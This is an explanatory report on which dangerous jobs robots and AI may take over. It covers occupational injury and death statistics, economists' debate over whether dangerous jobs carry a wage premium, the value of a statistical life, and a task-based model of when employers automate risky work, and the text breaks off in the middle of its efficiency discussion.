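# Which dangerous jobs AI and robots will take, and who is left with the risk

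## Which jobs are dangerous, and how is danger measured?

Dangerous work injures people or puts them at risk of harm. Examples include felling trees, repairing roofs, driving trucks, lifting hospital patients and breathing dust on the job for thirty years. Employers have long used machines for such work, and they are now adding robots and artificial intelligence (AI), often arguing that a machine can do the dangerous tasks in a person's place. This argument implies that fewer people will get hurt overall and that those who still do the work will be safer, but injuries can fall overall without the remaining workers becoming any safer.

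Roboticists often describe the work they hope to take over as "dull, dirty, dangerous." *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar et al., 2026) reviews 919 peer-reviewed robotics papers from 1980 to 2024 that use the phrase. Only 25 (2.7 percent) define any of the three words, and only 80 (8.7 percent) name a job that fits them, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. Other papers mention tasks such as "home care" or "space exploration," which are too broad to show which part of the work is supposed to be dangerous. Unless engineers name the job, they cannot look up how many people it hurts, or how. The reviewers, who work at a robotics laboratory themselves, examined how engineers argue for their robots and did not assess whether the robots help anyone.

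### Hazards, tasks and machines

A hazard is a source of possible harm at work, such as a fall, a vehicle, toxic gas or dust. Exposure means being near a hazard or in contact with it for some length of time. Risk combines the chance that harm follows with how bad the harm would be. An unguarded roof edge is a hazard even when nobody is on the roof, but the risk is then nil. A machine can therefore lower risk without changing the hazard, by keeping people away from it. Usually someone still has to go near the hazard to clear a jam, change a tool or fetch the machine when it stops. The danger to people that remains after a machine has taken over part of the work is called residual risk.

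Official statistics mostly describe jobs, but machines take over individual tasks. A task is a single piece of work, such as inspecting a weld or carrying shingles up a ladder, and a job is all the tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A machine may take over the most dangerous task in a job or a safe one, and the job title will stay the same either way. Yu (2026) also points out in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* that a tool can make a task quicker while leaving the noise or hazardous equipment in place.

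This report also distinguishes AI from robots. AI means software that turns data into predictions, text, images or decisions. A robot is a machine that acts on the physical world, and many factory robots repeat a fixed program with little or no AI. Software alone can draft a letter, warn a driver or spot a crack in a photograph, but it needs a machine to carry a load. The distinction matters because economists often rank occupations by AI exposure, a score for how far AI could technically assist with or perform an occupation's tasks. The score does not measure exposure to hazards or whether anyone has installed the technology, and Yu notes that robotics may matter in jobs with low scores.

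### Two ways to rank dangerous jobs

The most careful national count of deaths at work comes from the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) reports 5,070 deaths in 2024, the latest year available, based on more than 25,500 documents, from death registers to accident investigations. The bureau released its 2025 figures on nonfatal injuries in November 2026 but had not yet set a date for the 2025 count of deaths.

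Transportation incidents killed 1,937 of these workers. Falls, slips and trips killed 844, and contact with objects, equipment, animals or other people killed 756. Violence, including suicide, killed another 733. Total deaths were 213 lower than in 2023. Nearly half of that drop came from drug and alcohol overdoses at work, which have little to do with machinery and fell from 512 to 410.

A raw count says little about how dangerous a job is for the person who does it, because some occupations employ millions and others a few thousand. Statisticians therefore calculate a fatal injury rate, the number of deaths from work injuries per 100,000 full-time workers in a year. They count a full-time worker as 2,000 hours of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks), so that two people on half time make one:

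fatal injury rate = deaths ÷ total hours worked × 200,000,000

The rate for all US workers was 3.3 in 2024. It has changed little since 2015, when it was 3.4, and its highest point in that period was 3.7 in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026). The rate varies widely by occupation. The table uses figures from the bureau's *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*. The top five rows are the occupations with the highest rates on that list, and the bottom five are those with the most deaths.

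| Occupation (US, 2024) | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Logging workers | 110.4 | 51 |
| Fishing and hunting workers | 88.8 | 24 |
| Roofers | 48.7 | 104 |
| Structural iron and steel workers | 37.8 | 14 |
| Refuse and recyclable material collectors | 37.4 | 36 |
| Driver/sales workers and truck drivers | 25.7 | 950 |
| Construction laborers | 15.8 | 334 |
| Grounds maintenance workers | 20.9 | 239 |
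| Farmers, ranchers and agricultural managers | 19.4 | 175 |
| Miscellaneous agricultural workers | 19.0 | 147 |

No occupation appears in both halves. A logger's yearly risk of death is more than four times a truck driver's, but nearly nineteen truck drivers die for every logger, because the rates imply about 3.7 million full-time drivers and about 46,000 full-time loggers. Cutting drivers' deaths by little more than 5 percent would save as many people as eliminating logging deaths entirely. Trucking is therefore the priority if the aim is to save as many lives as possible, and logging is the priority if the aim is that nobody should have to run a logger's risk. Both aims are reasonable, and a company that advertises a robot for "the most dangerous job" has usually chosen one of them without saying so.

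Rates for small occupations also vary a lot from year to year, so several years of data are a better guide than one. Underground mining machine operators had 12 deaths in 2024 and a rate of 35.6; two more deaths would have raised the rate to about 41.5, above that of ironworkers. Nakajima and colleagues repeat a statistician's example of elephant trainers. In most years none die at work and the job looks among the safest, but so few people do it that a couple of deaths would move it to the top of the table.

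### A hypothetical crew of four

A machine can reduce the number of deaths in a job while raising the death rate among the workers who remain. In an invented case, four workers each run a 1 in 1,000 risk of being killed in a year. Their employer buys a machine and keeps one of them to attend it, at a risk of 2 in 1,000. The expected number of deaths per year falls by half, from 0.004 to 0.002, but the remaining worker's risk doubles.

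| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People doing the work | 4 | 1 |
| Yearly risk of death for each | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Expected deaths (the number of people multiplied by the risk each one runs) have halved. Across a thousand such workplaces, two people would die each year instead of four. But the attendant's own risk has doubled, and the occupation's fatal injury rate would rise from 100 to 200. An official could conclude that the machine had made the work deadlier by looking only at the rate, or that it was a success by looking only at the deaths.

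Automation can raise the risk per worker even if the hazard itself gets no worse. Suppose four workers each spend half the day on a dangerous task and the other half on harmless work. If a machine takes over all the harmless work and half of the dangerous work, one full-time job remains. The person in that job does the dangerous task all day, at twice the old risk.

In this example, total harm would fall as long as the attendant's risk stayed below 4 in 1,000, so the remaining person could become much worse off while the overall figures improved. The calculation also omits the three who left. They no longer face this hazard, but if they became truck drivers they took on another one, and a full account of the harm would have to include that risk.

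### Injuries that do not kill

Deaths are rare, and ranking jobs by nonfatal injuries gives a quite different order. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), private employers in the United States recorded 2.4 million nonfatal cases in 2025, or 2.3 for every 100 full-time workers. (The rate is calculated the same way as for deaths, but with a base of 200,000 hours.) About 842,500 of these cases kept someone off work for at least a day.

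Construction, which includes roofers and ironworkers, had 2.0 cases per 100 full-time workers, below the average for private industry and below retail (2.8) and health care and social assistance (3.2). Mining had only 1.1, but mine operators report under different rules, and the bureau cautions against comparing them with other industries. Registered nurses had a fatal injury rate of 0.4. Injury and death rates differ partly because they reflect different hazards. J. J. Keller's *Employee injuries, illnesses down 3.1 percent in 2024* (2026), which uses the bureau's data, reports that overexertion, repetitive motion and other bodily strain caused the largest share of the more serious nonfatal cases in 2023 and 2024. Vehicles are the leading cause of death, so a machine that lifts patients could prevent many injuries but almost no deaths.

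Deaths and nonfatal accidents can also move in opposite directions. Eurostat's *Accidents at work claimed 3 367 lives in the EU in 2024* (2026) counted 3,367 deaths in the European Union in 2024. The Brussels Times' *Workplace deaths rise across EU in 2024 despite fewer non-fatal injuries* (2026) reported that this was 45 more than the year before, while nonfatal accidents fell by 1.5 percent to 2.78 million. Construction had the most deaths and manufacturing the most nonfatal accidents. Anyone who claims that a technology has made work safer should say whether they mean fewer deaths or fewer nonfatal accidents.

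### Harm that never reaches the records

All of these figures depend on someone recording the injury. Nakajima and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 70 percent of occupational injuries are missing from administrative databases, and they give several reasons. Some workers are afraid to tell a supervisor. Some cannot afford to take time off, and in many systems an injury counts only if it leads to time off. Others get treatment outside the workers' compensation system, or do not connect a bad back or a cough with the job.

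The 70 percent is the highest estimate for the United States. *The work environment disability-adjusted life year for use with life cycle assessment* gives a range of 0 to 70 percent, so the true share of cases that go unrecorded is unknown. With 2.4 million cases recorded in 2025, that range would put the actual total anywhere between 2.4 million and 8 million. Matching records case by case gives firmer evidence. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* describes one such exercise in six US states. It found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures missed almost 340,000 injuries that caused lost work time, the compensation systems missed more than 180,000, and about 69,000 were missing from both.

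The undercount is worse on farms. *Estimating of the costs of nonfatal occupational injuries and illnesses*, a study of agricultural workers in Thailand, cites American research in which the bureau's survey missed 73.7 percent of cases on crop farms and 81.9 percent on animal farms. One likely reason is that the survey leaves out farms with fewer than 11 employees.

Deaths are harder to overlook, but official records still miss some. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* reports that when researchers in Australia compared coroners' files with official sources for 1989 to 1992, a third of deaths from work injuries appeared in neither the safety authorities' records nor the compensation agencies'.

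The gaps are probably widest in informal work, where people have no registration, contract or social insurance. There may be no employer to file a report and no insurer to receive it. Asking workers directly avoids some of this problem. In the international World Risk Poll, 18 percent of workers in 2023 said they had suffered harm at work in the previous two years, and 49 percent of that harm had gone unreported, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Nearly half of workplace harm goes unreported safety charity reveals*. By 2025 the share harmed had fallen to 16 percent, or about 610 million people. Nafradi, in *Quiet hazards at work are becoming harder to ignore*, suspects that many respondents think first of accidents when asked about "serious harm," so the survey may also miss illness.

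The largest omission is illness. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, estimates that there were 2.93 million work-related deaths worldwide in 2019, about 330,000 from accidents and about 2.6 million from disease (Nafradi). Takala, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2024), in *Global-, regional- and country-level estimates of the work-related burden of diseases*, arrive at nearly the same total, with circulatory disease (about 913,000 deaths) and cancer (843,000) as the leading causes.

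Nobody counted these deaths one by one. A lung cancer seldom comes with proof of where it began, so researchers work with an attributable fraction, the share of deaths from a disease that would not have occurred without the exposure at work. If a proportion *p* of the population has had the exposure, and exposure multiplies the risk of the disease by *R*, the usual formula is

attributable fraction = *p*(*R* − 1) ÷ [1 + *p*(*R* − 1)]

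If a tenth of people are exposed to a hazard at work and exposure doubles their risk of a disease, researchers assign about 9 percent of deaths from that disease to work. Takala and colleagues made equivalent calculations for 120 pairs of exposure and disease in 181 countries. Most of their percentages come from studies in rich countries, and they call their figures for individual countries, especially poor ones, approximate.

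The total also depends on which risks it includes. A joint estimate by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the ILO, published on WHO's *Environment, Climate Change, One Health and Migration (ECO)* page, covers a narrower set of risks and attributes almost 1.9 million deaths in 2016 to work. A newer ILO figure of more than 840,000 deaths a year, reported in UN News' *Long hours, stress and harassment* (2026), covers long hours, job insecurity, bullying and similar strains. Adding it to the 2.9 million would count some deaths twice, because Takala and colleagues had already included risks of that kind.

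The US census of fatal work injuries excludes deaths from illness unless an injury triggered the illness. A machine that takes people out of a dusty tunnel may prevent cancers that would have appeared decades later, but the fatal injury rate will not reflect this. The rate will also not reflect any illness caused by a machine that fills a workshop with fine dust.

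## Do dangerous jobs pay more?

American roofers die at work about fifteen times as often as the average worker, and many people would expect this to raise their pay. If it does, their employer has a financial reason to make roofs safer or to send up a machine, because workers would accept lower wages for safer work. If it does not, removing the danger does not reduce the employer's wage costs. Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether workers are paid more for taking risks.

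The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the attractions and drawbacks of different jobs in the same neighborhood tend to balance out, so an employer has to pay more to fill unpleasant jobs. Economists call the extra pay that a job carries because it is dangerous or unpleasant, other things being equal, a compensating differential. Smith's claim is about jobs that are open to the same person. Investment bankers earn more than roofers for safer work, which is consistent with his claim because few roofers could take a banker's job instead.

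### How competition could put a price on risk

In the 1970s the economists Sherwin Rosen and Richard Thaler turned Smith's remark into a model. Firms differ in what safety costs them. An insurance office can be almost perfectly safe for very little money, while a logging company would have to spend heavily just to halve its risk. Firms for which safety is expensive tend to offer higher wages instead. Workers also differ in how much extra pay they would need to do dangerous work. Those who mind danger least take the dangerous, better-paid jobs, and the rest accept lower pay for safer ones. Plotting these matches on a graph gives a curve on which wages rise with risk.

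A little algebra shows why economists care about the slope of that curve. Suppose that an extra dollar of pay adds *a* to a worker's satisfaction, that one small unit of extra risk takes away *b*, and that wages rise by *s* dollars for each unit of risk. Moving to a slightly more dangerous job then changes the worker's satisfaction by

change in satisfaction = *a* × *s* − *b*

If the result were positive, workers would crowd into dangerous jobs and push the wage down. If it were negative, they would leave, and employers would have to pay more. In equilibrium it is zero, so *s* = *b* ÷ *a*, the sum for which a worker would just accept the extra risk. A researcher who measures *s* from wages therefore also measures how much workers think the risk is worth. *Measuring Job Risks When Hedonic Wage Models Do Not Do the Job* (Ferreira, Martínez-de-Morentin and Erro-Garcés, 2024) sets out the same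 condition to test it.

The theory that dangerous jobs pay more assumes that workers know the risks and can change jobs easily. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022) point out in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* that not every worker has to be well informed, because the wage depends mostly on the people who are close to taking or leaving the job. But some workers must be able to leave. Mas (2025), in *Non-Wage Amenities*, therefore sees the theory as a sharp test of competition. In a competitive market no worker could do better by switching employers, so a lack of extra pay for danger suggests that the market is not competitive.

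### From a wage to the value of a statistical life

Researchers usually look for the premium with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how pay varies with one factor while holding others constant:

ln(wage) = *α* + *β* × risk + (education, experience, industry and so on) + error

The coefficient *β* is roughly the proportional rise in pay for each extra unit of risk. With risk measured in deaths per 100,000 workers a year, the formula that Kniesner and Viscusi use is

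VSL = *β* × average hourly wage × hours worked per year × 100,000

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people accept for a small added risk of death, divided by that risk. If *β* were 0.002 and workers earned $25 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, each extra death per 100,000 workers would add $100 to annual pay, and the VSL would be $10 million.

The division is easier to see without the regression. Neri, in the lecture slides *Labor & Personnel Economics*, gives as a typical result that workers earn $7,600 more a year (in 2007 dollars) for an added 1 in 1,000 risk of death:

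$7,600 ÷ 0.001 = $7.6 million

A thousand such workers would together receive $7.6 million a year, and on average one of them would die. That figure is the sum of what many workers each accept for taking a small risk. Nobody has agreed to die for that amount, and it doesn't measure what a particular person's life is worth.

US agencies use the VSL to decide how much a regulation may reasonably cost. Lee and Taylor (2017), in *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job*, report that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Transportation used a VSL of about $9 million in 2016 dollars. They also cite a government review of 115 major regulations in which up to 70 percent of the benefits came from preventing early deaths, so a mistake in the VSL can change which rules seem worthwhile. In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a money value on lives saved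 when it sets limits on fine particles and ozone, according to a New York Times article quoted by Gelman (2026) in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*.

The quality of the estimates depends heavily on the measure of risk. Early researchers often assigned every worker their industry's average death rate, treating a mining company's clerks as if they faced the same risk as its miners. In 2004 W. Kip Viscusi used the national census of fatal injuries to calculate separate rates for 720 combinations of industry and occupation. In mining, administrative staff had a death rate of 0.5 per 100,000, while laborers and helpers had 1.8 times the industry's average. Kniesner and Viscusi review 68 articles with 1,025 estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL). Among US estimates based on the census, the median is $11.1 million in 2015 dollars, and the middle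 half range from $7.2 million to $16.8 million. They settle on $11 million (in 2019 dollars) for a death and $98,000 for an injury that causes at least one missed workday.

If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $11 million, each additional annual death per 100,000 workers should add $110 a year to each worker's pay. At 2024 death rates, a registered nurse would get $44 a year for the risk of being killed at work, a truck driver about $2,800 and a logger about $12,100. Even if the theory is right, loggers may well get less, because the people who mind danger least tend to take the most dangerous jobs and accept less for the risk. Kniesner and Viscusi report a VSL of only $500,000 to $900,000, based on how soldiers responded to US Army reenlistment bonuses. Estimates for Alaskan fishing crews run from about $4 million to $12.6 million, and the highest fell to $6.6 million once the researcher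 allowed for unmeasured differences between workers and between boats.

These figures leave out most occupational disease because researchers compare wages with deaths from injuries. The figures therefore cannot show whether stonecutters are paid extra for breathing dust.

### The case against the premium

Peter Dorman and Les Boden reject both the theory and the estimates in *Risk without reward* (2021), a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank. They first point out that many high-risk workers are poorly paid. The 1.5 million nursing assistants in the United States have more than twice the average injury rate, and their median pay barely exceeds the poverty line for a family of four. In a 2023 blog post on the paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman notes that any regression of pay on risk starts out with a strongly negative relationship. Researchers then add variables until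 the relationship turns positive, and they have to decide when to stop.

A defender of the model would answer that nursing assistants might earn even less in a safe job. So the dispute is about what the regression leaves out and whether workers can bargain as the model assumes.

The model of higher pay for dangerous work assumes full employment, so that workers can always find another suitable job. Dorman and Boden argue that they usually cannot, because most labor markets have some unemployment. A worker might want an extra $5,000 a year to accept a certain risk when safe jobs pay $40,000. If she can be sure of a safe job, the employer must offer $45,000 for the dangerous one. But if leaving carries a 10 percent chance of spending the year out of work on $20,000, her alternative is worth $38,000 on average, and $43,000 is enough to keep her. Unemployment has cut the premium from $5,000 to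 $3,000, although she dislikes the danger as much as before. Bender and Mridha, in *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials*, build a simple model with the same result and find support for it in US survey data, where estimates of the premium that ignore local unemployment can be much too low.

Employers also know more about the dangers of their workplaces than applicants do, and they have good reason not to disclose the worst ones. Dorman and Boden add that the risk variable is poor because it assigns each worker the average risk for a large group and omits fatal diseases.

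Their most serious statistical objection concerns employers. Suppose a regression leaves out something that affects pay. The estimate will then be

estimated *β* = true *β* + *γ* × *δ*

where *γ* is the effect of the missing factor on pay and *δ* shows how far that factor rises with risk. Skill raises pay, and skilled workers tend to choose safer jobs, so leaving out skill makes *δ* negative and the premium looks too small. But some employers pay everyone well because they use expensive equipment or face little competition. If those employers also run more dangerous workplaces, *δ* is positive and the premium looks too large, or appears where there is none. Dorman told Gelman that every economist who reviewed the paper thought the bias from skill was the important one. He thinks they have it backwards. The formula cannot settle this, because both biases may be present and neither factor is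 easy to measure.

Researchers can account for unmeasured skill by comparing each worker's pay with his or her own pay in other years. Hintermann, Alberini and Markandya did this for workers in the United Kingdom in *Estimating the Value of Safety with Labor Market Data*, using death rates for narrowly defined industries. In an ordinary cross-sectional analysis, they found a significant pay premium for risk, but the implied value of a statistical life was implausibly large and changed greatly as they added or removed industry and occupation variables. The premium disappeared once they allowed for lasting differences between workers and for the possibility that pay and risk influence each other. They concluded that if a premium exists, statistical problems and the changing labor market keep researchers from detecting it.

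The evidence from the rest of Europe is also weak. Ferreira and colleagues combined accident statistics with a survey of working conditions in many European countries in 2010 and 2015, and found little sign that riskier jobs paid more. They also found that people who saw their work as risky or unpleasant were less satisfied with it. If pay fully made up for danger, workers in dangerous jobs should be as satisfied as similar workers in safe ones. Some of the gap may reflect unhappy workers judging their workplace more harshly, but it is hard to reconcile with full compensation.

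Their result also means that workers may care a great deal about a risk even if they are paid no premium for it. If *a* × *s* − *b* is not zero, the wage slope *s* does not equal *b* ÷ *a*, so an economist who inferred a VSL of zero from these workers' wages would be mistaking their lack of bargaining power for indifference to death.

Finally, researchers may be more likely to submit, and journals to publish, results that show a premium. Kniesner and Viscusi describe an analysis in which correcting for this bias cut the VSL by 70 to 80 percent, to about $1.1 million. When Viscusi applied a similar correction to studies based on the census of deaths, the average fell much less, from $14.0 million to $9.6 million. The bias comes partly from which estimates researchers choose to highlight. The corrected VSL is $11.4 million using every estimate in those articles, but $4.4 million using only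 the one that researchers present as the best in each article.

### Following workers and inspecting factories

Following workers over time may also hide the extra pay for danger. A roofer who leaves a bad firm for a good one often gets higher pay and better scaffolding at the same time. A researcher who tracks only the roofer sees pay rise as risk falls, and may conclude that danger carries no premium or even lowers wages. *Job Dispersion and Compensating Wage Differentials* (Sullivan and To, 2013) argues that such differences in overall job quality can explain the weak results in earlier research. *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility* (Lavetti and Schmutte, 2018) used Brazilian records from 2003 to 2010 and found that the usual methods of following workers worsened the downward bias in estimates of the premium. It argues that researchers can recover the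 effect of risk on pay by also allowing for lasting differences between workplaces.

This weakens the British result but does not prove that British workers received a premium. *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti, 2023) describes how panel data reduced the bias from unmeasured skill, then exposed other biases that nobody had properly dealt with.

Lee and Taylor studied random safety inspections instead of relying on workers who change jobs. Between 1987 and 1997, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) randomly chose factories in twenty high-risk industries for surprise inspections, and factories had to correct most violations within 30 days. If employers pay more for dangerous work, wages at the inspected factories should then have fallen relative to wages elsewhere. Using records on about 65,000 factories, Lee and Taylor estimate that an inspection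 cut the death rate by 1.4 per 10,000 production workers, or about half, and that these workers' pay fell by 2 to 3 percent relative to pay at uninspected factories.

In 1997 dollars, pay fell by 20 to 25 cents an hour for each 1 in 10,000 reduction in the yearly risk of death. At the lower figure,

$0.20 × 2,000 hours × 10,000 = $4 million

which is $5.7 million in 2016 dollars. The higher figure gives $7.0 million. Fringe benefits fell as well, and including them raises the VSL to $9.4 million.

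This is better evidence than a wage survey. Lee and Taylor compared each factory with itself over time, so a factory that always paid well could not distort the result. Pay for office staff and managers did not change significantly, so the fall in wages probably wasn't caused by firms running short of money after paying for repairs. But the study has weaknesses. A death triggers its own inspection, so the researchers had to drop factories where someone had died before the scheduled visit. That left no earlier deaths at the inspected factories, so the researchers could estimate the drop in risk only by comparing them with uninspected ones. Part of the lost pay may also reflect fewer nonfatal injuries, in which case the VSL is too high.

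In a first reaction in the comments under Gelman's 2026 post, Dorman asked which factories cut pay. He argued that if the adjustment comes through new hires, it should be larger where turnover is high, and someone should be able to visit a few plants and document it. He said a premium in Alaskan fishing would not surprise him, since the dangers are vivid and good deckhands are probably scarce. That concession narrows the dispute, because the theory predicts premiums where workers can see the risk and easily find other work.

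Mas doubts that markets are competitive enough for the theory to hold in general, and concludes that wage regressions have mostly failed to produce reliable values for working conditions. He prefers to study which job offers people accept or refuse. Overall, the evidence supports a premium for some workers, including production workers in dangerous American factories in the 1990s, but not the claim that dangerous jobs generally pay extra for their risk.

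### Who gets the premium

Dorman and Boden, critics of the idea that dangerous jobs pay more, observe that researchers have found larger premiums for white, native-born, unionized and better-paid workers than for Black, immigrant, nonunion and low-paid ones. Kniesner and Viscusi, who defend the idea, report much the same pattern.

Joni Hersch and Viscusi found that legal immigrants from Mexico to the United States faced larger risks than native-born workers and received less compensation for them. The gap in pay for fatal risk was widest among immigrants who did not speak English well. Other researchers found that Black workers also faced greater risks than white workers for less compensation.

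Minding danger less would not explain why these workers get less extra pay for more danger. In an earlier study of smokers, Viscusi and Hersch reasoned that workers who are more willing to take risks would choose a point further along the same wage curve, with more danger and more extra pay. More danger with less extra pay implies that employers offer these workers a different curve, on which pay starts lower and rises more slowly with risk, so they cannot get the terms that others get for the same danger. Kniesner and Viscusi call this a segmented market, while Dorman and Boden see it as an effect of unequal power.

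Union members in the United States appear to get more extra pay for dangerous work than other workers. Of ten US studies that compared premiums for fatal risk, eight found a higher value of a statistical life for union members and two found no significant difference. Unions can learn about hazards and warn their members, and they can bargain for people who would never quit over safety by themselves. The British evidence is less clear. Hintermann and colleagues note that studies from the 1980s and early 1990s found smaller premiums for union members, although one later study found the opposite after accounting for how workers end up in unions and in risky jobs.

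Income matters as well, because safety is something people buy more of as they get richer. Kniesner and Viscusi cite estimates that a 10 percent rise in income raises the VSL by 5 to 7 percent in the United States and by about 10 percent elsewhere. Economists have used this relationship to extend the US figure to other countries:

| World Bank income group | Average VSL |
|---|---|
| Low income | $107,000 |
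| Lower-middle income (includes India) | $420,000 |
| Upper-middle income | $1.2 million |
| High income | $6.4 million |

These are projections from the US value and average incomes. They are estimates of what people might accept for a risk, not evidence that any employer in a low-income country pays it. Direct estimates from outside the United States are often unreliable, because death records vary in quality and, as Kniesner and Viscusi found, researchers tend to judge their results against the American figure. Informal workers are even harder to study because official records often miss them.

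### What an employer saves by removing a risk

The size of the premium can decide whether a safety machine pays for itself. Suppose that twenty workers each run a yearly risk of death of 50 in 100,000, about the same as an American roofer's, and that a machine could remove the risk while all twenty keep their jobs. In this invented case, the employer's saving on wages is the premium that the workers no longer need:

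| VSL implied by the workers' pay | Premium per worker | Yearly saving on wages |
|---|---|---|
| $11 million | $5,500 | $110,000 |
| $420,000 | $210 | $4,200 |
| No premium | $0 | $0 |

In each row, the machine prevents one death every hundred years on average. If it costs $50,000 a year, wages alone justify buying it only for the first group. Employers who respond to wages will therefore tend to protect well-compensated workers first, even when poorly compensated workers face the same danger.

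An employer who replaces workers with a machine saves their whole wage, whether or not the work was dangerous, and has to weigh that saving against the cost of the machine. If dangerous work pays no more than safe work that needs the same skills, the employer saves no more in wages by automating the dangerous work first. Insurance premiums, fines, damages and lost output may still give the employer a reason to do so.

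The premium also affects who benefits when a job becomes safer. If pay fully compensates for danger, workers lose the premium along with the risk, and those who were only just willing to do the job end up no better off. If there is no premium, workers keep their pay and gain the whole benefit of the added safety, but their employer saves nothing on wages by providing it.

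## When does an employer replace a person in a dangerous task?

Economists usually study an employer's choice between a worker and a machine with a task-based model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks and assumes the employer gives each task to whichever can do it more cheaply. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known version. Their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) explains how machines take over tasks from people and how new tasks appear.

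### How the task-based model works

Suppose that making a product takes a long list of tasks, and that *z* stands for a task's place on the list. A worker earns a wage *w* and completes *a*ₗ(*z*) units of the task in a year. A machine costs *r* a year and completes *a*ₖ(*z*) units. The employer chooses the machine when

*r* ÷ *a*ₖ(*z*) < *w* ÷ *a*ₗ(*z*)

The employer compares the cost of one unit of the task when a worker does it and when a machine does it. If a worker on $50,000 a year fits 10,000 parts, each part costs $5. A machine that costs $80,000 a year and fits 20,000 parts brings that down to $4, so the employer buys it even though it costs more per year than the worker.

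*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses this rule to define an automation frontier, *z*\*. It ranks tasks by how well machines do them compared with people. Machines do every task below the frontier, and people do the rest. The machine must also be technically able to do the task, so even a cheap robot will not replace a roofer if it cannot climb a ladder.

When the frontier moves up, two forces act on wages. Machines take tasks away from people, which lowers the demand for labor (the displacement effect). They also make production cheaper, which raises output and with it the demand for labor in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). In the simplest version of the model, spending is the same on every task and the total amounts of labor and machinery are fixed. The effect of a small move in the frontier is then

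change in ln(*w*) ÷ change in *z*\* = ln(cost by hand ÷ cost by machine) − 1 ÷ (1 − *z*\*)

Suppose machines do 40 percent of tasks and take over another 1 percent. Displacement lowers wages by about 1.7 percent. If the machines do those tasks at half the human cost, higher productivity raises wages by 0.7 percent, so wages fall by about 1 percent overall. In this example, wages would rise only if the machines cost less than 19 percent as much as people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines "so-so" technologies if they are good enough to replace people but bring only small gains in productivity.

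By contrast, a technology raises the demand for labor when it creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that roughly six in ten American workers in 2018 had job titles that had appeared since 1940. Estimates for single decades are much less certain. In one series, 11.4 percent of labor in 2000 was in job titles added during the 1990s, while another series, built from different job catalogs, puts 4.4 percent of employment that year in new work.

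Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement (the creation of new tasks for workers), and slower productivity growth. Their model does not imply that the new tasks are safe, and they can include dangerous work such as clearing jams from a sorting machine.

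### Adding danger to the decision

The task-based model has no term for danger. Two tasks with the same wage and the same machine cost look identical in it, even if one of them kills people. The extension below is not Acemoglu and Restrepo's. It is a deliberately simple rule for one employer, who automates when

*c* < *w* + *s* × *p* × *V*

- *c* is the yearly machine cost per worker replaced ($40,000 in the example of the parts).
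- *w* is the wage without any premium for risk.
- *s* is the employer's share of injury cost, the part of the harm from injuries that the employer pays through wages, insurance, fines, damages or lost output. It usually lies between 0 and 1.
- *p* is the worker's yearly risk of death.
- *V* is the value of a statistical life (VSL).

*s* includes extra pay for danger, so *w* excludes it to avoid counting the employer's cost for the same risk twice.

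In this example, a machine costs $58,000 a year for each worker it replaces, the worker's annual risk of death is 1 in 1,000, slightly lower than an American logger's, and the VSL is $10 million. The expected harm, *p* × *V*, is $10,000 a year, and the employer pays some share of it. The table shows what the worker costs the employer at two wages.

| Employer's share of injury cost (*s*) | Worker on $50,000 | Worker on $30,000 |
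|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.5 | $55,000 | $35,000 |
| 0.8 | $58,000 | $38,000 |
| 1 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

At a wage of $50,000, the employer buys the machine only if *s* is above 0.8. At $30,000, even an employer who pays for all of the harm keeps the person, because the person costs $40,000 with harm included and the machine costs $58,000. The risk would have to reach 2.8 in 1,000, about two and a half times a logger's, before that employer would buy the machine.

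So a person can remain in a dangerous task for two different reasons. At a wage of $50,000 with *s* at 0.5, the machine costs less than the worker when all the harm is counted, but the employer keeps the worker because it doesn't pay for $5,000 of that harm. Making employers pay a larger share would change the decision. At a wage of $30,000, the worker costs less even if the employer pays for all the harm, so raising *s* would not change the decision, but a cheaper machine or a higher wage would.

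The rule also assumes that the machine removes the whole risk. If people still have to attend it, and their residual risk is *q* for each worker replaced, the condition becomes

*c* < *w* + *s* × (*p* − *q*) × *V*

A machine that removed half the risk would save the employer at most $5,000 in injury costs, so the employer would not buy it at either wage. At the $50,000 wage and *s* = 1, the employer would buy a machine only if it removed more than 80 percent of the risk.

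A machine that an employer buys only because of injury costs is also an extreme case of a so-so technology. It produces no more than the $50,000 worker did, and it costs $8,000 more if injury costs are excluded. Its only benefit is safety, with no productivity gain to raise the demand for labor elsewhere.

### Is it efficient to leave the low-paid worker there?

Economists often call a choice efficient when no alternative would let the winners compensate the losers and still come out ahead. By that test, keeping the $30,000 worker is efficient, because the work costs $40,000 a year with a person, including the full value of the risk, and $58,000 with a machine.

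There is a serious argument for accepting this result. The machine costs $28,000 more than the wage and lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000, so it costs $28 million for each death it prevents. If guardrails or better trucks elsewhere save a life for $10 million, the same money could save nearly three people, so someone who cares only about the number of deaths should want it spent there.

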